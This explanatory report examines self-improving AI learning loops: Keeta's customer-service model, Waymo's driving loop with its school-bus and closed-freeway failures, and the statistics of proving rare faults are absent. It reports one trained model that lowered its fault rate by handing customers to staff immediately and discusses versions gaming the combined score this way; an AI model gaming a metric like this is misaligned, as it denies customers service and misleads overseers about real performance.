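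The live comparison was a weak barrier, since the developers built V2 from V1 even though V1 trailed the incumbent by eight points. The promotion rule requires the live comparison to confirm a version's suitability, but it doesn't specify how large a deficit would disqualify a version.

V4 and V5 did not differ significantly from GPT-5.4 (p = 0.85 and 0.47). This doesn't show that they were equally good, because V5's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points worse to 6 points better. In its last period, V5 trailed by 3.29 points on refunds and compensation and led by 5.87 on food quality, but each comparison was based on few ratings.

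Across the six versions, the combined score and the live gap ranked 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.67 for Nubank's four versions. A random order would agree at least this well only about 3% of the time. But both measures improved over the three months, so other changes could have produced some of the agreement.

For Keeta, matching GPT-5.4 may be enough to justify the switch. V5's median reply time was 27.7% shorter, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. That figure excludes the cost of research and the extra staff needed to run an in-house model.

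### A model that avoided faults by handing customers over

Jiang and colleagues also trained V4 with two simpler methods, using the same 280 corrections. When they trained it to copy the corrected replies, it began making tool calls continuously, and they stopped after testing it on a single case.

The other method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer the corrected reply to the faulty one. The resulting model transferred customers to an employee in its first turn. It passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, but its confirmed fault rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than V5's.

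The fault rate was low because the model made so few decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault rises from 1% in a conversation with one decision to about 6% in a conversation with six. A team that chose versions by fault rate alone would have preferred this model to V5. But the model's combined score was 56.61, so it failed the promotion rule by a wide margin.

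The rule would be less effective against a milder form of the problem. Suppose V4 resolves ten cases correctly but words its replies badly, so each case both passes the simulation and counts as a confirmed fault. If a new version wrongly hands those ten customers to an employee, it loses ten passes but avoids ten faults, so its combined score stays the same and it can still qualify for release.

V5 might have moved slightly in this direction, since it had fewer passes and fewer faults than V4. Its handoff rate would help show whether it did, but Jiang and colleagues don't publish handoff rates for any version. The satisfaction ratings may not help, because they cover only conversations the agent handled.

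The two simpler methods failed here but might work under other conditions. Jiang and colleagues blame the small number of corrections, noting that copying worked well in the initial training, which used about 50 times as much data. They report only one result for each method, and slower training or a mix of old and new examples might have prevented the collapse.

### What else could explain the results?

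Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, for instance to fix defects, so some of the improvement from V0 to V5 may come from better software. Each change reached the in-house model and GPT-5.4 at the same time, which keeps the comparison within each period fair. But a fix could help one model more than the other, so changes in the gap between the models don't necessarily come from training.

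The simulator's fidelity is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues have not yet compared simulated and live conversations on customer behaviour, length, tool use or kinds of failure. Alcobaça and colleagues did make some of these comparisons at Nubank.

Jiang and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement but acknowledge that it is not autonomous. The in-house model produces the conversations and acts as its own teacher, while outside models find the faults, assign their causes and write the corrections.

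This dependence also affects the final test, because the same inspection procedure selects faults for training and judges the 559 simulated conversations. If the procedure wrongly treats a harmless phrase as a fault, training will remove the phrase and the test will record an improvement. Using different cases for training and testing doesn't prevent this.

People could provide a more independent check. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) describes a customer-support system that collects labels during live work, including which of two replies is better and what knowledge is missing. Keeta's support staff could label a random sample of V4 and V5 conversations without knowing which version produced each one. If they also found about half as many faults in V5's conversations, the improvement would be much harder to attribute to the outside model's preferences.

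## How do driverless-car operators use the loop, and where has it failed?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs a learning loop much like Keeta's, but on cars that carry passengers. Outsiders can check parts of it because other people's cameras record some failures and regulators publish documents about them.

### Training in simulation and learning from the road

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three models. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates artificial surroundings, and the Critic grades the driving. Waymo adapts all three from one large model. The large versions need too much computing power for a car or for mass simulation, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them.

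The inner loop runs entirely in closed-loop simulation. The Driver acts, receives rewards or penalties for what it did, and gradually learns to prefer the rewarded actions. The outer loop starts from driverless trips on public roads:

1. The Critic searches the records of those trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better way of handling each flagged event and trains the Driver on it.
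3. The changed Driver runs in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the fix works.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, riders and local communities also report problems, and experts weigh the measurements before a release. The Critic reviews millions of road miles a week, far more than people could.

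Waymo used to train the Waymo Driver mainly on records of human driving, but it now has far more records of driverless miles. The analysis by Ross and colleagues supports this change in training data.

The three models share an origin, which is a weakness because the Critic may miss the same things as the Driver. Waymo recognises part of this risk and warns that without a discerning Critic, the Driver could end up "grading its own homework". Neither post gives the Critic's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the Critic and the Driver make the same mistake.

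Each car also has a guardrail, a separate validation layer that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

### Altering a recorded drive

In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which generates what a car's cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) would pick up in an artificial scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive 3D environments from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar readings as well as pictures.

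Engineers can take a recorded drive and alter it in three ways:

- **Driving action:** they send the car along a different path, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- **Scene layout:** they change the road, the traffic signals or what other road users do.
- **Language:** they type an instruction that changes the weather or the time of day, or ask for an entirely invented scene.

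This goes beyond log replay. Some other simulators rebuild the scene from recorded images, which break down when the simulated path strays too far from the recorded one. The World Model generates what is missing. If the car's sensors never recorded the area behind a parked lorry, the model has to generate it, and the result can look right without matching the real street.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers these its most realistic simulations because they come from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't measure distances with lasers, so the model still has to generate the lidar readings.

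Waymo has published clips of these scenes but no measurement of their fidelity. The clips address only one of the four standards for judging a simulation, realistic appearance. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the company says internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. Its competitor Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own method of comparing how its system drives in simulation and in the real world. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, thinks developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

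### How a software update sent cars past school buses

School buses in the United States flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August, Waymo began releasing software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the rollout came in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on to get out of the way. The older feature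 had not caused this before the update, so testing the two parts separately might not have revealed the fault.

The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned from the news about an incident in Atlanta that happened the same day, and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down its other side. Waymo gave no location for its case and the descriptions differ, so these may be two separate incidents. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

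In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo found the fault through observability, but eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions.

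Waymo told NHTSA that it had successfully validated the fix before release but didn't describe the tests. Transport Topics' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the company had simulated encounters with stopped school buses. The public record doesn't show whether the August software passed an unrealistic test of these encounters or was never tested on them. Waymo's filing also doesn't explain why the validation layer, which is supposed to check traffic laws, let the cars proceed.

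### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. These violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout ended only on 17 November and some cars may still have had the old version. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company declined because it believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers.

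Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. This kind of recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Every affected car already had the November update, so the notice did not change how they drove.

The violation on 19 December is stronger evidence because it came a month after the rollout ended. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video in which a car slows but doesn't seem to stop completely while an adult and a child cross in front of it towards a school bus. By the time of that report, the district's bus cameras had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, and children were visible in seven of them.

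The buses have their own cameras, which record a violation whether or not Waymo's Critic recognises it. This gives the district its own evidence to dispute Waymo's view of the fix. But the cameras film only what happens near the buses, so they can't give a total for Waymo's whole fleet. The published counts also measure different things. Waymo counted 12 citations that it linked to one fault, while the district counted 22 passings in one city, whatever the cause.

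Waymo and the district also collected data together on different light patterns and conditions. The company told the newspaper that it was reviewing what it had learned and that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but it gave no figures.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

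*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. It describes how a Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere advise driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

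The November update was meant to stop cars from prioritizing a clear road for the bus over staying still. On 12 January, the car stayed still until remote staff gave it the wrong answer, so this failure probably had a different cause from the autumn ones. Failures that look identical on a bus camera can need different repairs, so developers also need the car's own trace and its messages to remote staff.

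The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have misread a clear picture, in which case better training or a second opinion might help. If the picture was blurred, late or badly framed, Waymo would need to improve what its assistants see. It is also unclear how the car would have behaved if nobody had replied.

One person's mistake was enough to send the car past the bus. Remote assistance here is like human approval of a refund, and Anthropic's study of paid testers showed how easily people approve something dangerous. A safer design might treat the remote assistant's answer as one piece of evidence and keep the car stopped while its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm. The car would occasionally wait too long beside a bus with a faulty arm, but that is much less harmful than hitting a child.

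A simulated test of this failure has to include the assistant as well as the street. Using only details from the published incidents, developers could vary:

- whether the car approaches from a side street or from the opposite direction;
- the pattern of the bus's lights;
- whether other drivers pass the bus first;
- whether the assistant answers correctly, answers wrongly or doesn't answer.

The car would pass the test only if it stayed stopped until the bus turned off its red lights and withdrew its stop arm. The tests should also include buses with inactive signals, where the car should keep driving.

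On 14 January, the district reported another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route. When the NTSB published its account in March, it was still investigating the incidents in Austin and had not determined a probable cause.

### Did the fix reduce the violations?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

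NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced them. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout, and nearly a year passed between then and the new inquiry. If 40 of 100 incidents happened in those eight weeks and 60 in the following 51, the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to about 1.2, even though most incidents came after the fix. A proper comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus instead of violations per week, because schools close for holidays and the number of cars changes.

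Waymo's statement has a similar weakness, because a driverless car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first case Waymo found. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but part of that period was the summer holiday. Waymo would need to publish violations per encounter to show how much has changed.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company released a fix. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again.

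According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. New software improved recognition, changed those priorities and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

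The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

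On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day. Rides on city streets continued. The state will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections are effective. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It also noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after May.

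Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November while still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers reported on 30 November that there was still no fix. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

This operating limit protects road workers even if Waymo does not know the cause. For school buses, the company instead relied on the software update and declined to keep its cars away from schools at busy times.

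However, the freeway limit makes the next fix harder to test. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but in its account of 200 million driverless miles, it argues that neither supervised driving nor simulation can replace experience without a human driver. A specialist might take over before the car enters a closed lane, so nobody would see what the car would have done. Developers can use closed-loop simulation to continue the drive without the intervention, but the result depends on the simulator's fidelity. When driverless freeway rides return, Waymo could begin with a few cars on routes without planned roadworks and have remote staff watch for unexpected closures.

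### Can simulation prepare a car for events it has never met?

Waymo built the World Model partly so that engineers could generate dangers, such as a tornado or an elephant, that may be too rare for its cars to record often enough for training. Genie 3's broader training also lets engineers explore situations that the fleet has never observed. Transport Topics reports that Wayve and Tesla, two other developers of self-driving technology, have built generative simulators too.

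Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of AI in physical machines, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also sees poorly understood risks in designing robotaxis with synthetic data: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. She thinks only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that developers don't test enough.

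Koopman's first point is compatible with Waymo's reason for simulating rare events, because a generated tornado can expose a fault even if the simulator leaves out many other dangers. But the point does mean that a clean record in simulation can't be treated as proof that no dangers remain. Waymo itself says that driverless operation reveals situations that simulations may smooth over.

Simulations of rare events are harder to check against ground truth. Developers can compare a simulated common event, such as a car cutting in, with recordings, but they have few or no recordings of a robotaxi encountering an elephant. If the simulated elephant always moves in a straight line, the Driver may learn to pass too close to a real one, and the Critic may rate this as acceptable. Developers can check parts of the scene separately, such as braking distances or how lidar reflects off large animals,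 but these checks don't test the animal's behaviour.

Waymo's known failures mostly involved ordinary things, such as stopped school buses and rows of cones, rather than rarities such as elephants. Engineers can easily think of these things, but they are less likely to think of the particular combination that causes trouble, such as a stopped bus and software that calculates that the car is blocking it, or an assistant who gives the wrong answer. Once they have imagined the right scene, developers still need to test the Waymo Driver in it and set a suitable pass condition.

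Waymo's February announcement included a clip, generated by its World Model, of a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The February clip doesn't show that Waymo had tested whether the Driver would stop for a flood.

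## How much can the loop prove about rare failures?

After several fixes, the refund agent handles a million conversations without paying anyone twice. The fault may still be there, because a clean record can only put a likely upper limit on how often a fault occurs, and that limit is weak for rare faults.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every conversation has the same small chance p of a double payment, independently of the others. The chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies:

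(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the shop finds no instance of the fault in a million conversations, the fault probably affects fewer than three in a million.

A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the shop would need 30 million conversations, which would take 25 years at 100,000 a month.

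The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the shop's checks catch only half of the double payments, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. OpenAI's search for new misbehaviour could also miss rare faults, since it was meant to catch only those that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

The independence of the conversations matters just as much. Double payments happen when the payment service times out, and timeouts cluster during outages. If the million conversations included only three outages, and the agent behaved the same way throughout each one, the shop has effectively tested the agent three times. Three outages without a double payment are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% per outage.

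### Why 275 million miles?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

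The stronger claim that the cars are safer than people takes many more miles to demonstrate. If the cars were 20% safer, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If they were 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. Safer cars also have fewer deaths to count, so measuring their death rate precisely takes more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone and need other methods, including simulation.

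By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car that drove off. With one death, the limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the same claim would require about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a service that has driven mostly on city streets.

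Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the company's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet added about 100 million in six months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

### Waymo's crash record

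Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and how many Waymo had. The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
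|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. It weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by area.

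It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the 200-mile figure would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

The intervals don't capture all of the uncertainty. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it doesn't measure safety in snow, because Waymo's current cities get so little.

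Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made their own comparison, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They kept only the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, its overall rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

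Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets probably account for some of the difference in injuries. The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

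Even with these reservations, the reduction in injury crashes is too large to be explained by chance or any one flaw in the method. But crash rates miss failures that don't cause collisions, so the school-bus violations don't appear in the table.

### Does an old version's record count for a new one?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the 2016 calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A learning loop violates this assumption because each release changes the system.

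Waymo pools its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. But the recent miles can prove little by themselves. In Phoenix, Waymo's cumulative rate was 0.58 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025 and 0.56 six months later. These figures imply roughly 12 injury crashes in the 23.5 million miles driven between the two dates, or 0.5 per million. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.26 to 0.89, so the newer software could be much safer than the old or considerably worse.

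An old version's record can reasonably count as evidence for a new one if developers have good reason to think the change doesn't affect the behaviour being measured. For example, if the shop only rewrites its agent's greeting, two million conversations without a double payment still count. Developers should still run both versions through the same payment scenarios to check that they behave alike, and make sure customers' requests haven't changed.

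It can be hard to tell what a change will affect. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an interaction between new software and an older feature, so the millions of miles driven before the update contained no evidence about it.

Developers can also give old evidence partial weight. Insurers do something similar when they set a price for a new risk, and call it credibility weighting. Suppose the shop has two million clean conversations from the old version and 100,000 from the new one:

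- Using only the new conversations, the limit is 3 in 100,000.
- Counting each old conversation as a tenth of a new one gives the equivalent of 300,000 conversations, and a limit of 1 in 100,000.
- Counting old and new equally gives a limit of 1 in 700,000.

The limit depends mostly on the weight, which is a judgment about how similar the versions are. The shop should choose the weight before looking at the new results. It should also publish the limit based only on new conversations beside the other limits.

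A pooled record is better evidence about the process that approves new versions than about any one version. Waymo uses its crash data partly to check whether its release procedure works. But each release is only one trial of that procedure, so after 20 releases without a serious new fault, the chance of one in the next release could still be as high as 14%.

### Simulating dangerous cases more often

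Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. If developers know how often a situation occurs in live use, they can simulate it far more often and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Each simulated run gets a weight:

weight = how likely the situation is in live use ÷ how likely it is in the simulation

Suppose the payment service times out in 1 of 1,000 live refunds, and the agent pays twice in 2% of timeouts. The true failure rate is then 1 in 50,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated refunds would most likely contain no failures at all. Developers instead simulate a timeout in half of the 10,000 runs:

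| | Runs | Double payments | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 5,000 | 100 | 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 |
| No timeout | 5,000 | 0 | 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998 |

The estimate is (100 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to be as precise.

The large weights are a danger, however, because a single double payment without a timeout would add 0.0002 to the estimate, ten times the original total. Five thousand clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000 among ordinary refunds. The estimate is therefore precise only for failures caused by timeouts, and developers have to look for other causes separately.

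In driving, the dangerous event is usually a series of actions by other vehicles. If a simulated car cuts in with 30% probability where a real driver would do so 0.3% of the time, the run's weight falls to a hundredth, and a second such action reduces it to a ten-thousandth. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to choose when to make such moves. They trained the cars only on critical moments, because most moments of driving carry no risk and add nothing to the training.

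On 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, the car being tested crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 312 runs with the trained cars. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and 91,000 on average with the trained cars, about 2,100 times fewer.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a test for outside assessors, who can't inspect a company's software. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so simulated traffic that imitates them produces too few. The researchers therefore give each simulated driver a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust these chances until the simulation produces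 the same mix of crashes as real roads.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash statistics.

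They then tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. That gap is so large that even a fairly inaccurate simulator would be enough to show that the software crashes more often than human drivers. They also found that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the problem. The crash estimate applies to daytime driving in dry weather on streets with a 30-mile-an-hour limit.

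*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, without accounting for how likely each one is. This avoids collecting large amounts of traffic data, but a car could score well and still crash often if the few scenarios it handles badly are common. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes another source of error, counting near-identical scenarios as separate failures.

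### Situations that the simulator never generates

Weighting can correct the frequency of a situation only if the situation appears in the simulation. If the dummy payment service never sends money before timing out, for example, no run will contain a double payment. The estimated rate of double payments will then be zero whatever the weights, and it will look precise because every run gives the same result.

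Feng and colleagues state this condition formally. The method is unbiased only if the simulation can produce every situation that could lead to a crash in the traffic it represents. "Unbiased" here means that the method's results match, on average, those from their ordinary simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. Their simulation varied the roads and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. Similarly, a simulator that contains only roads and traffic leaves out mistakes by remote assistants.

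A wrong frequency is much easier to fix. If timeouts occur in 1 of 200 refunds rather than the assumed 1 of 1,000, the estimate is five times too low, but developers can get the true figure from live records and recalculate the weights without rerunning anything.

Live records can also indicate how much the simulation might be missing. I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often new situations will appear, based on the number of situations that have appeared exactly once. If the shop sorts 100,000 traces by situation and 40 situations appear only once, then about 40 in 100,000 future conversations will involve a situation the shop has never seen. That is 20 times the estimated rate of double payments. Most of those conversations will probably go well, but neither the traces nor the simulation can show how many.

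Developers can fill some gaps by starting from real accidents. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds real crashes that resemble the current simulated scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the simulated dangers more realistic, but it can't supply a kind of accident that nobody has recorded.

### Choosing the best of 20 versions

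A loop can also mislead developers when they use the same tests to choose between many versions. Suppose 20 versions of the refund agent are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and each takes its own test of 500 cases. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 1.34 percentage points

On average, the highest of 20 such scores is 1.87 standard errors, or 2.5 points, above the true rate. The top-scoring version will therefore score about 92.5%, and developers may mistake its luck for an improvement.

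If all 20 versions run on the same 500 cases, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes this particular error smaller. But developers will usually study the failed cases and change the agent to pass them, so the score can rise even if the agent does no better on other cases. Keeping training and test cases separate, as Keeta does, doesn't prevent this if developers keep choosing versions by their scores on the same test cases.

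The simplest remedy is to test the winner on fresh cases, where its expected score returns to 90%. The team also has to run the current version on these cases, in case they are easier than the old ones. If each case takes 20 minutes to write and check, 500 cases take about 167 hours. The team can reduce this work by saving fresh cases for versions it seriously intends to release, and moving them into the regression tests afterwards.

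Another remedy is to limit what developers learn from the test. A separate team could run it and report only whether a version scored at least 93%. If 20 versions each had a true pass rate of 90%, the chance that at least one would still reach 93% by luck is about 22%. A version with a true pass rate of 92% would reach the threshold less than a quarter of the time. Developers also couldn't learn from the failed cases, because they wouldn't see which ones failed.

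A planned A/B test measures the effect on real customers. The shop decides in advance which result matters, how many customers to include and when to stop. Otherwise, it could keep checking until the new version happens to be ahead. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

The shop needs about 3,200 conversations with each version to detect a rise in the success rate from 90% to 92%. It needs about 2.4 million with each, or roughly four years of conversations, to detect a fall in double payments from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. An A/B test can therefore show whether a new version serves customers better, but it will seldom show whether a rare fault has become less common.

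### Do more loops always mean more safety?

Each turn of the loop can remove a known fault, and Keeta's confirmed faults fell over five updates. This is some evidence that more turns make a system safer, but they don't guarantee it. A release can also introduce a fault, and the harm from the new fault may be much larger or smaller than the benefit of the fix.

Suppose each release removes a fault that causes one failure per million conversations, but has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that causes 20 per million. Nine releases in ten improve the system, but releases still add one failure per million on average (−1 + 0.1 × 20). A net increase in failures becomes more likely as the system matures, because developers usually fix the most common faults first, so later fixes prevent fewer failures.

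A limited release is more likely to expose a frequent fault than a rare one. In 100,000 conversations, a fault with a rate of 20 per million has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a rate of 1 per million has less than a 10% chance. The loop is therefore fairly good at stopping frequent faults, provided that someone notices them and can restore the old version quickly, but rare ones can accumulate.

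Some fixes replace one danger with another. Liu and colleagues warn that a car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may be hit from behind, so their assessment measures excessive caution as well as collisions. When other cars cut in front of it, Autoware Universe avoided every collision but overreacted in about four cases out of five. A test that counted only collisions would not have detected the overreactions.

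Waymo's record is also uneven. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A simpler explanation than cautious braking, which might contribute, is that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The published totals combine crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from behind with those in which it hit the vehicle in front.

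A system can also become less safe without any change to its software. Suppose a driverless car has one failure per million miles in clear weather and 20 in snow. If its operator expands to colder cities and snowy miles rise from zero to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises from 1 to 2.9 failures per million miles. Earlier rounds of the loop won't have reduced the failures in snow if the cars had never encountered snow.

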